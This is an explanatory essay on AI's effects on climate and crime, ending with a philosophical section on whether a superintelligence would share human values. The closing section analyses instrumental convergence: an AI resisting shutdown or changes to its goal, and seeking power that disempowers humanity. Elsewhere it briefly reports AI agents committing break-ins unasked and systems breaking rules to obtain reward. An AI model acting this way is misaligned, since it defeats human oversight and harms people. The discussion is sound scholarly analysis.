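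The world is adding clean power quickly. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year. Data centres' extra demand over five years is about half of one year's increase in renewable output.

### Measured savings

Nobody has measured how much AI has reduced the world's emissions. Several companies have published results for their own products, but these rarely show how many tonnes of CO2 the AI saved.

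In one of the best-known examples, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a system to predict wind farms' output a day and a half ahead, so that their operators could promise deliveries to the grid. This raised the economic value of the wind energy by about 20 per cent compared with wind farms that made no advance promises, so the figure doesn't show how much better the system was than an ordinary forecast. The predictions don't make the turbines generate more electricity, so they reduce emissions only if they let grid operators keep fewer fossil-fuel plants running on standby.

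Amazon says an AI system that chooses packaging, along with other changes, has saved over 3 million tonnes of material since 2015, but this figure doesn't show how much was due to AI. Chefs in more than 3,000 kitchens use Winnow's AI cameras to track what they throw away, and have reduced their waste significantly. That reduction is easier to credit to the product, because the chefs change their menus in response to what the cameras record, but kitchens that buy the cameras probably already wanted to waste less.

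In materials science, AI has predicted far more materials than anyone has made. DeepMind's GNoME identified more than 2 million possible crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar panels. But a predicted crystal cannot reduce emissions until somebody has made it, tested it and found a way to produce it cheaply. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia note that scientists have experimentally produced only 0.01 per cent of next-generation solar materials. AI could speed up the testing, though only 2 per cent of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to AI-focused companies.

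AI has more clearly helped people adapt to climate change than helped to stop it. Google's Flood Hub forecasts floods up to five days ahead and issues alerts in more than 80 countries. A family that moves to higher ground in time benefits even if emissions don't fall. Any account of AI's net effect should therefore include these forecasts, but not count them as emissions cuts.

The research literature presents AI's environmental effects more favourably than the measurements do. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment. They judged that 82 per cent of the environmental studies presented AI's effects as positive and 8 per cent as negative.

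The optimism depends on what researchers chose to study. Most studies examined a particular application, such as a smart electricity grid, and 92 per cent of those were positive. Only 11 per cent of environmental studies considered wider effects such as rebounds, and 53 per cent of those were positive. An engineer who builds a tool to save energy will test whether it does, but has little reason to ask how its users spend the money they save. The 82 per cent is a count of authors' conclusions, so it is weak evidence about the size of any benefit.

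Energy companies have also been slow to adopt the tools. In an IEA survey, they named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Another is access to data, since policies that make electricity data openly available cover only 10 per cent of the world's consumption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* is about the gap between AI's own energy use and the spread of these tools. The IEA expects poorer countries to achieve a smaller share of the energy savings than their share of industry, buildings and transport would suggest, partly because less of their equipment is digital and their efficiency rules are weaker.

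Stern doesn't think markets will close the gap by themselves. In a statement published by the London School of Economics, where he works, he warned that without active public policy, companies may have weaker commercial incentives to apply AI to climate change than to use it to influence what people buy. An advertising system earns money for its operator, while much of the benefit of a cleaner grid goes to people who never paid for the software.

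With data centres emitting 360 million tonnes a year, AI would offset those emissions if it achieved about a ninth of the cuts in Stern's lowest estimate. That seems quite achievable by 2035, although greater oil production or faster economic growth could still cancel out the gain. The IEA analysts in RiEnergia similarly think people have overstated both the fear that AI will "supercharge climate change" and the hope that AI alone will solve the emissions problem.

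### Emitting now and repairing later

Some people defend AI's emissions by arguing that a more powerful AI could solve climate change. Altman said in 2023 that a really powerful superintelligence would not find climate change particularly difficult to address. The following year, Schmidt said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back and still have the problem. If they are right, a few years of extra emissions are worth accepting because AI could later repair the damage.

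Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, argue that betting on AGI to solve climate change makes the problem worse. The race to build AGI could bring forward a tipping point for catastrophic and irreversible climate change, they write, and there is little reason to expect AGI before it is too late. They say AI's energy demand will reach 3 per cent of global consumption by 2030 and fossil fuels will meet most of the increase. They also cite a United Nations report that warming could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century.

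The best reply is that the race's direct emissions are too small to bring any tipping point much closer. The 3 per cent matches the IEA's projection for all data centres' share of the world's electricity, but their share of all final energy use would be below 1 per cent. At 360 million tonnes a year, data centres would emit 3.6 billion tonnes of CO2 in a decade, while the world emits about 40 billion tonnes every year. A decade of data-centre emissions would therefore bring forward any given level of warming by about a month. It would add less than 0.002°C, based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2.

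By the same arithmetic, Schmidt's bet looks better than his critics allow. If a superintelligence brought the world's entire switch to clean energy forward by one year, it would prevent about 40 billion tonnes of emissions. Emitting 3.6 billion tonnes in the attempt would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by 9 percentage points, leaving aside every other effect of building such a machine. But the bet succeeds only if the machine arrives in time and is aligned, people can put its solutions into practice, and the damage is still reversible.

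Hattiangadi and colleagues mainly doubt that AGI will arrive soon. They consider it very improbable because nobody has a precise roadmap to AGI and AI research could run into unforeseen bottlenecks. That conclusion is too strong, since not knowing the route is a reason to consider a wide range of dates, including some early ones. But even a fairly early date might be late for the climate. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2035 and the world had kept emitting 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for the nine years before, those emissions would total 360 billion tonnes and add about 0.16°C of warming.

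To help, a superintelligent AI must also aim to repair the climate in a way that people would accept. A misaligned system might have no goal related to the climate, or it might pursue a lower temperature at the expense of everything else, a danger examined in a later thought experiment about climate control. Comparing the emissions AI adds with those it prevents leaves out this risk. A system could reduce net emissions and still do more harm than the warming it was built to stop.

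Even an aligned superintelligence would need solutions that people could build. The IEA has estimated that almost half the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations, so better research could help a great deal. The rest will come from technologies already on the market, which are often held up by shortages of equipment and permits. By the bottleneck formula, faster thinking adds little there. According to *Energy and AI*, a typical cable factory takes three to four years to build, and delivery times for power transformers have nearly doubled in two to three years. Data centres need the same transformers, so building more of them to develop superintelligence could delay some wind farms.

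Removing CO2 from the air would also take a lot of energy. Each tonne requires at least 120 kilowatt-hours, a thermodynamic minimum that no invention can lower. Removing the 360 billion tonnes emitted by 2035 would take at least 43,000 TWh, about 1.4 times the electricity the world uses in a year. Today's machines need more than ten times the minimum. A superintelligence might design machines that come much closer to it, or find a way to make rocks and plants absorb the gas using sunlight, but somebody would still have to install the equipment or spread the rock over very large areas.

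A quicker option would be to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which could cool the planet within a year or two. The CO2 would stay in the air, so governments would have to keep spraying, probably for generations, and the oceans would continue to become more acidic. Governments would also have to agree on a target temperature, and countries such as Russia and Bangladesh might prefer different ones.

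Some damage would be beyond repair. A superintelligent AI could lower the temperature, but it couldn't bring back people who had died in heatwaves, and it would be unlikely to rebuild a coral reef with all its species. An ice sheet that has begun to collapse may not regrow for thousands of years, even in a cooler climate. These losses will mount the longer the planet stays hot, so cooling it in 2040 would prevent more of them than the same cooling in 2080.

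Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions has an independent 50 per cent chance of being met. The chance that all four are met is then one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. That is enough if the machine would speed up the switch to clean energy by two years, but it is below the 9 per cent needed if the machine would speed it up by only one. On carbon alone, the bet on data centres is therefore arguable, provided the machine would not arrive without the extra emissions. If it would arrive anyway two years later, on cleaner power, the extra emissions would only bring it forward by those two years.

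Schmidt's remark goes further because it treats the climate goals as lost. If governments took that as a reason to delay cutting global emissions by a year, the delay would add 40 billion tonnes, about eleven times what data centres would emit in a decade. At the same odds of one in sixteen, the machine would have to bring the switch to clean energy forward by sixteen years to make up for it. The promise that AI will repair the climate later could do far more harm by weakening climate policy now than data centres do directly. Hattiangadi and colleagues would have a stronger case if they based it on this danger.

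Companies can also build AI without relying on coal or gas. In the United States, slow grid connections are pushing developers towards on-site gas plants. The IEA expects such plants to supply data centres worldwide with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. American data centres could use more wind and solar power, as European ones do, but some would have to wait longer for a connection or pay more for batteries. Burning gas instead causes more emissions, and its main benefit is that data centres can open sooner.

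## Does AI reduce or increase crime?

AI does both, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Police forces have used software to predict crime since about 2010, and the field trials have found modest benefits or none. Criminals now use AI to write convincing lies, imitate people's voices and break into computers. Americans reported losing nearly $900 million in 2025 to crimes involving AI. That figure leaves out victims who never realised AI was involved, and some of the crimes would have happened without AI.

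### Predicting where crime will happen

Crime clusters in a small number of places, so a patrol car does more good on some streets than on others. Police have long marked these "hotspots" on maps. In place-based prediction, a police department sends software a record of each reported crime, with its type, time and address. The software divides the city into squares about the size of a block, scores each one, and puts the highest-scoring squares on a map for the next shift. Officers visit those squares when they have time, and seeing them there may deter a burglar.

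PredPol, once the most widely used product of this kind in the United States, borrowed its method from models of earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, write the expected rate of crime in a square at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual crime rate, estimated from the past 365 days. Each earlier crime, at time *t*ᵢ, temporarily raises the risk, because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the extra risk fades. If θ were 0.3 and ω were 0.1 a day, a burglary would at first add 0.03 expected crimes a day to its square, and that extra risk would halve about every week.

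The team tested the method against professional crime analysts in two divisions of the Kent police in England. The algorithm and an analyst each picked 20 squares per shift, but no officers acted on the choices. The algorithm's squares contained 9.8 per cent of crimes in Maidstone and 6.8 per cent in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8 and 4.0 per cent for the analyst's. The squares covered about a thousandth of the land, so both did far better than chance.

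In three divisions of Los Angeles, police officers patrolled with maps made by either an algorithm or an analyst. Over 510 days, a random draw decided which map they received, and they weren't told which it was. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using the algorithm's maps cut burglary, car theft and theft from cars by 7.4 per cent. Patrols using the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect.

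This result is weaker than it sounds. The 7.4 per cent reduction is relative to an estimate of crime with no directed patrols, although CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's collection of programme reviews, describes it as relative to the analysts' patrols. The team got the figure by comparing days when officers spent a long time in the squares with days when they spent little. Officers went there in their spare time, and they have more of it on quiet days, so low crime may have caused some of the patrolling.

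The random draw allows a fairer comparison. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. The trial was too small to detect a difference of a few per cent, so the algorithm may still have helped, but these counts don't show that it did. Two of the seven authors were co-founders of PredPol and three were advisers to it.

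In 2012, police analysts in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a different model to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. They marked the squares where the chance was at least 40 per cent. In each of three pairs of similar districts, one district, chosen at random, sent officers on overtime to the marked squares, and the other sent them to places with recent crimes. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of RAND, a nonprofit research institute, found no significant difference in crime between the two groups.

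Six districts are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. The monthly meetings at which commanders were supposed to agree on tactics also never took place, and the hours that officers put into the programme fell by more than 60 per cent as it went on. Two districts under one commander had 35 per cent less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months, but the researchers picked out that result after the trial, and the reduction did not last.

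A larger experiment in Philadelphia randomly assigned 20 districts to one of three kinds of patrol or to business as usual. According to the *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, property crime was 31 per cent lower than expected where a marked car patrolled the predicted areas, but CrimeSolutions rates the programme "No Effects". Both descriptions can be fair, because so few crimes happen in a handful of 500-foot squares that chance alone could produce a fall of that size.

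Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the product's later owner has made prediction part of a wider set of police software, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. The think tank also reports that about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, almost never matched a reported crime. Any forecast for a single small grid square will usually be wrong, so a better test would be whether the software predicted crime more accurately than a map of the past year's crimes.

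More recent work has not settled the matter. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) reviewed 161 studies and found strong evidence in only six. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) still wanted more randomised trials. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* compared places in one large American jurisdiction where the software had sent officers with places where it hadn't. It found that the officers' presence reduced serious property and violent crime, but also led to racially disproportionate arrests, including in traffic incidents, where officers have a lot of discretion.

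Prediction seems more useful when it suggests what to change. Risk terrain modelling scores places by features such as liquor stores, bus stops and vacant buildings, and the R Street Institute reports that crime fell in several cities that acted on the scores. For example, a city can board up vacant buildings, and the boards keep deterring burglars and drug dealers after police patrols leave.

### How patrols create records

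Crime-prediction software learns from police records, and police record more crime where they spend more time. *FairSense* (2025), a study of how automated decisions affect fairness over time, describes how this can create a feedback loop. After a brief rise in crime or a bad forecast, police send extra officers to an area. The officers discover more offences, and the new records make the software predict more crime there.

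Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police start with 11 records from A and 9 from B. They have ten patrols, and each records three offences a week wherever it goes. The software sends seven patrols to the district with more records and three to the other. After one week A has 32 records and B has 18. A's share has risen from 55 to 64 per cent, and it will approach 70, although the districts are equally safe. If the software divided the patrols in proportion to the records, A's share would stay at 55 per cent, so the original error would persist without growing.

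Defenders of the software reply that most records of burglary and car theft come from victims, who report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose victims in each district also report 30 crimes a week:

| Records the software uses | A's share at the start | After 1 week | After 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols' discoveries only | 55% | 64% | 69% |
| Discoveries and victims' reports | 55% | 56% | 57% |
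| Victims' reports only | 55% | 51% | 50% |

Using victims' reports weakens the loop a great deal, and software that uses only those reports avoids it. If the patrols in A deter some burglars, reports from A will fall and the software will start sending officers elsewhere. The reply therefore holds up fairly well for the Los Angeles trial, which covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. It fails for drug offences, which usually nobody reports, so police records depend largely on where officers look. The best-known demonstration of the loop, a simulation for Oakland, California, used drug records.

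Victims' reports are also biased, because people who distrust the police report less crime. If residents of one district report six in ten burglaries and residents of another report four in ten, the first will appear to have 60% of the burglaries even if both have the same number. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns police to be careful about such differences in reporting. Recorded crime is only a proxy for safety, and a police force can lower the figure by discouraging reports. This danger grows as the AI used to lower recorded crime becomes more powerful.

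Replacing predictive software with older methods doesn't remove bias. In a simulation of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than ordinary hotspot policing, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. A city that looked only at the first few months might therefore choose the method that turned out worse. Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations, but the pattern varied with the type of crime and the algorithm.

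### Predicting who will be involved

Person-based systems score individuals. Chicago's Strategic Subject List began with a model of who might be killed. The model counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, and gave some weight to links one step further away. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and left local commanders to decide what to do about them.

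*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed over the next year. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although only nine of them were, against five in the comparison group. Police told the researchers that they had checked the list for suspects after shootings. This may have helped them catch some gunmen, but it also put people under suspicion because they had been listed as in danger.

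The model found people at unusually high risk of being killed. About 0.7 per cent of those on the list were killed that year, more than 200 times the rate for Chicagoans with no criminal record. But the list included only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims, so even perfect protection for everyone on it could have prevented less than 1 per cent of the killings.

Commanders had almost no guidance on how to protect anyone, so their officers mostly just made more contact with the people listed. A better plan already existed in focused deterrence, in which police warn the people most involved in violence and offer them help, such as social services. The R Street Institute cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found that violence fell.

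The same institute describes a case in Pasco County, Florida, where an algorithm flagged residents, some of them children, as likely offenders. Deputies visited them repeatedly, often at night, and former deputies said they were ordered to keep up the pressure until people moved away or sued. In 2024 the sheriff's office paid four residents $105,000, admitted violating their constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme permanently.

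The European Union's AI Act has restricted predictive policing since February 2025. It forbids anyone to sell or use AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The ban doesn't generally cover forecasts of where crime will happen.

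The Act clearly rules out an automated list of future burglars, but it might not have stopped Chicago's, the best-known list of this kind. The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling. Chicago's police edited their list by hand before they sent it out, so a lawyer could argue that profiling was not its only basis. The first version also predicted who would be killed rather than who would kill, and the ban doesn't mention predictions about victims.

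### Crimes committed with AI

AI makes some crimes cheaper. Suppose a swindler spends $5 worth of time on each target, one target in a thousand pays, and the average payment is $2,000. Each attempt brings in $2 on average, so the scheme loses money. If AI does the work for 5 cents per target, the scheme makes a large profit and the swindler can try it on millions of people. Some of them could once spot a scam by its bad translation, but AI can write fluently in almost any language.

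AI also makes people easier to impersonate. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which AI-generated likenesses posed as senior colleagues. Extortionists can also use AI to make fake intimate pictures of someone and threaten them with the results. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Such an operation would once have needed a team. In all these cases a person chose the victim. AI agents have also carried out break-ins without being asked to, which raises a separate question about AI systems' priorities.

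The *EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) from Europol, the EU's police agency, describes similar uses of AI and warns that fully autonomous AI could one day run entire criminal networks. It draws largely on police intelligence, which is good evidence of what criminals do but poor evidence of how often they do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, also treats AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fraud as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

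The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has published one of the few official counts of AI-related crime. In 2025 it received about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of roughly $890 million. It received just over a million complaints in total that year, with losses of nearly $21 billion, so AI featured in about 2 per cent of the complaints and 4 per cent of the losses. Total losses rose by more than $4 billion from 2024, and AI would account for only about a fifth of that increase even if every AI-related loss was new.

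The true share could be much higher, because victims rarely know whether a person or AI wrote the message that fooled them, and many never complain. The count could also be too high, because a victim may mention AI when the swindler only claimed to be selling an AI investment. Measuring AI's net effect would also require knowing how many of these victims the same criminals would have cheated without AI, which complaint forms can't show.

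AI also protects people from crime. The US Treasury credits machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year, slightly more than the losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints. The two figures cover different years and victims, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but judging whether AI makes crime worse requires looking at its benefits as well as the losses. In a US government competition that ended in 2025, AI systems found 54 of 70 security flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. Finding flaws could help thieves as well as software companies, which also need to repair them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

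### Watching everyone

A superintelligent AI might nearly end some kinds of crime by watching everybody all the time. Most burglars would give up if they were certain to be caught. The AI could also detect domestic violence that patrols can't see and send help to the victim. Crime records would no longer depend on where officers patrolled, which would end the loop in which police record more crime in the places they patrol most and then patrol those places more. Some violence would remain, because people in a rage don't always think about being caught.

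The best-known argument for surveillance on this scale concerns technologies that could destroy civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful), and some have been grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

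The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, or solve serious problems between states. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would cause destruction for its own sake.

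Ordinary policing might not be enough. Suppose a million people could each cause such a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. The chance that at least one tries is then about 63 per cent a year. If police stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the yearly risk would fall to about 1 per cent, but the risk over a century would still be about 63 per cent. To keep the risk for the whole century near 1 per cent, they would have to stop about 9,999 attempts in 10,000.

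Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and human officers look at anything suspicious. He thinks nobody should be confident that his "vulnerable world hypothesis" is false, though he doesn't claim it is true. He thinks that even if it is true, the case for surveillance must be weighed against its dangers, including "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests safeguards, such as blurring people's identities and requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's use.

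His argument therefore supports universal surveillance only if a technology would let many people cause mass destruction and milder measures, such as controlling the materials, would fail. It doesn't support surveillance to catch ordinary criminals such as shoplifters. That limit could be hard to maintain, because a government that already had the recordings would be under pressure to use them to solve murders, and then less serious crimes such as robbery.

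False alarms would also be a serious problem. If the machine mistook an innocent act for a crime only once per person per century, it would still raise about 220,000 false alarms a day in a population of eight billion. A superintelligence might be much more accurate than that, but greater accuracy would also make it better at enforcing bad laws.

Societies often change a law after some people have broken it. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. The committee whose report led to the change heard from gay men who could have gone to prison for their private lives. If the police had caught every offender, fewer of these men would have been free to speak. People also need privacy for things that no law forbids, such as leaving a religion or planning to vote against the government, and many would avoid doing these things if officials might be watching.

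Abuse of power is the stronger objection. In Pasco County, the victims of a small and crude system could hire lawyers and sue in a court the sheriff didn't control. A government that watched everyone could also watch the lawyers and judges, and learn of any opposition before it organised. Bostrom's safeguards would help only while the bodies that had to give approval stayed independent. If such a government could never be removed, its rule might itself be an existential catastrophe.

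Much ordinary crime can be reduced without surveillance. Surveys suggest that theft of and from vehicles in England and Wales has fallen by about four fifths since the mid-1990s. Researchers credit much of the fall to better car security, including electronic immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key. AI could prevent a lot of theft by inventing more devices like these.

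## Would a superintelligent machine share human priorities?

A superintelligent machine would share human priorities if its makers managed to give it those priorities, or if great intelligence produced them by itself. Most writers on AI risk doubt that intelligence alone would do so. A machine might understand burglary and drought better than anyone alive and still not want to prevent them. Some philosophers disagree, because they think reason leads any rational being towards morality. Some also argue on economic grounds that a machine with no concern for people might still do better by leaving them something than by taking everything.

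### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a mind could outthink every physicist and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and his argument depends heavily on this definition. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because the man might plan brilliantly around the preference.

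The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Two guests at a party may both know that the last bus leaves at eleven, but only the one who wants to go home walks to the stop. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including any facts about right and wrong, and keep the same final goals. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some beliefs do motivate action, a strong enough existing desire could outweigh them.

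The thesis sounds odd partly because every clever mind we know is human. Bostrom's example is the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the bawdy television comedian Benny Hill, who had nearly identical brains even though they seem very different. Even an intelligent alien would be a product of evolution and would probably care about food, injury and its young, but a machine need not care about any of these.

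All this concerns what is possible, which tells us little about what is likely. Bostrom also addresses likelihood, arguing that it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human values. That argument was more persuasive in 2012 than it is now, when developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing. But a machine mainly learns from this writing what people value, and it could know that without sharing those values.

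### Would reason make a machine moral?

Immanuel Kant thought that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not, and that reason alone can move someone to obey it. In one of his examples, a man borrows money on a false promise to repay it. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, so the man can't consistently will that everyone act as he does. On this view, a superintelligent machine that cheated people would be making a mistake in reasoning. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) observes that arguments for risk from superintelligence have to reject this tradition, because they assume that a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent.

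*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) defends that assumption against two arguments. One is that moral thinking is a kind of thinking, so someone better at reasoning in general should be better at reasoning about right and wrong, and a superintelligence should see that making paperclips for ever is not worthwhile. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But the connection between intelligence and morality is loose even among people. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in physics, were ardent Nazis.

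Dung replies that a machine could be the best moral reasoner in the world without being motivated by its conclusions. It could write excellent papers on ethics while still making paperclips. It could also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips.

But people do reconsider what they live for. Dung suggests that the human counterpart of a machine's final goal may be a basic drive, such as the drive to eat, which nobody revises. This argument is weak, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. His suggestion that humans and machines may differ here is stronger. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, engineers choose what to reward and the system gets better at obtaining it. They can train a very capable system on almost any reward, including a meaningless score in a video game. Dung leaves open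 whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce a system able to do nearly everything.

The other argument, which Dung takes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, draws on the theory of ethics. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it. A superintelligence would then have to have some motivation to act morally. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that believers in objective truths are more likely to reject the link, so the true figure is probably lower.

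Dung argues that even if both opinions are correct, people would be no safer. The link between judgement and motivation is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Philosophers who accept the link can still allow that a machine might announce that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. They would say that the machine never really judged killing to be wrong, much as they might say of a psychopath who talks fluently about duty.

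Dung's replies show that intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, doesn't guarantee morality. A committed Kantian will object that his case relies on Hume's view that a machine can be motivated only by what serves its existing goals, which Kant denied. But the Kantian still has to show that any machine clever enough to be dangerous must also have a kind of reason that can motivate it independently of those goals, and nobody has done so.

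Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the usual argument for catastrophe has two premises: superintelligent AI would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, which people have and which includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. Because the premises rely on different senses of "intelligence", they can't be combined to support the conclusion.

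The obvious answer is that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. To take control, a machine would have to break into computers, persuade officials and perhaps design weapons. These are all means to an end, and none requires evaluating whether the end is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They don't count this as a danger from superintelligence, but that distinction matters rather little for preventing the damage.

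Even if Kant was right and every superintelligence would arrive at the correct values, those values might not favour people. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* suggests that a machine that understood the universe far better than we do might discover some purpose in which humans don't matter. Both this possibility and the common assumption that correct values would favour people are guesswork.

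### The step from useful power to catastrophe

A machine needn't hate people to harm them. Instrumental convergence, the other thesis in Bostrom's 2012 paper, explains why machines with quite different goals might all come into conflict with humanity. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some means, such as resources and continued operation, help an agent to achieve almost any final goal.
2. Intelligent agents tend to notice such means and pursue them.
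3. Therefore intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably pursue many of the same means.

A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them with more computers, and none after somebody switches it off. So even if it has no fear of death, it has a reason to avoid being switched off and to resist engineers who try to change its goal. Bostrom thinks that keeping the same goal matters even more than survival for software, since a program could accept deletion if a copy carried on with the same work. However, a machine might sometimes change its own goals, for instance so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

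Most people want money and hope to stay alive, but hardly any try to conquer the world. The case for catastrophe therefore needs a further premise, that many intelligent agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a machine wouldn't necessarily disempower humanity just because it would gain by doing so. He accepts that power is useful for most goals. Money would help him too, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. In his view, you would also have to show that the machine cares so little about the consequences that it would go ahead.

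Advocates of the premise usually answer that the machine would be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He doubts that training would produce extreme misalignment, because language models already have a good grasp of ordinary morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

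That exchange is weak evidence. It shows that the model could identify the right answer, but Dung's point was that a machine can do this and still not act on it.

Thorstad is more convincing about the mathematics. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seemed to show that, for most goals, a machine does best to stay switched on. In a simplified case, a machine can either shut down, which is one state, or stay on and choose among three other states. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the time, the machine does best to stay on.

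Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", nine states in which the machine only counts sheep and from which it can never return. One of those nine gets the highest reward in three quarters of the random assignments of rewards, so by the same reasoning most machines would choose to enter Dreamland. If this reasoning is sound, engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If that seems absurd, then counting states is a poor way to predict what a machine will do. He adds that a real machine acts on the values its training gave it, which are not assigned at random, just as it is not just luck that a person would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her.

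This is a good objection to using the theorems to predict behaviour, but it doesn't affect the simpler argument about digits of pi, which doesn't rely on counting.

The best reply to the rest of Thorstad's case can be drawn from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), although the paper is about rivalry between the United States and China and doesn't respond to him. It stresses that a machine could do terrible harm as a by-product. It quotes Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose hill stands in the way of a hydroelectric scheme. The engineers don't hate the ants or want power over them. Thorstad's bank example is persuasive because the man in it cares about other people, but it is uncertain how much a machine would.

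Rendall and colleagues also argue that competition will select for ambition. Governments will want AI that increases their own influence, and those that hold back are likely to fall behind those that don't. If so, training would push machines towards the decent behaviour that Thorstad expects, but it would also reward some of them for accumulating power. Rendall and colleagues cite AI systems that have already knowingly broken rules to obtain a reward.

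Thorstad also asks his opponents to prove more than they need to, namely that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic power. One such agent might be enough. If developers built 20 superintelligent systems and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of seeking such power, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64 per cent. Others might stop it, so much depends on whether any single system gets far ahead. Thorstad hasn't shown that catastrophe is unlikely, only that it doesn't follow from the usefulness of power.

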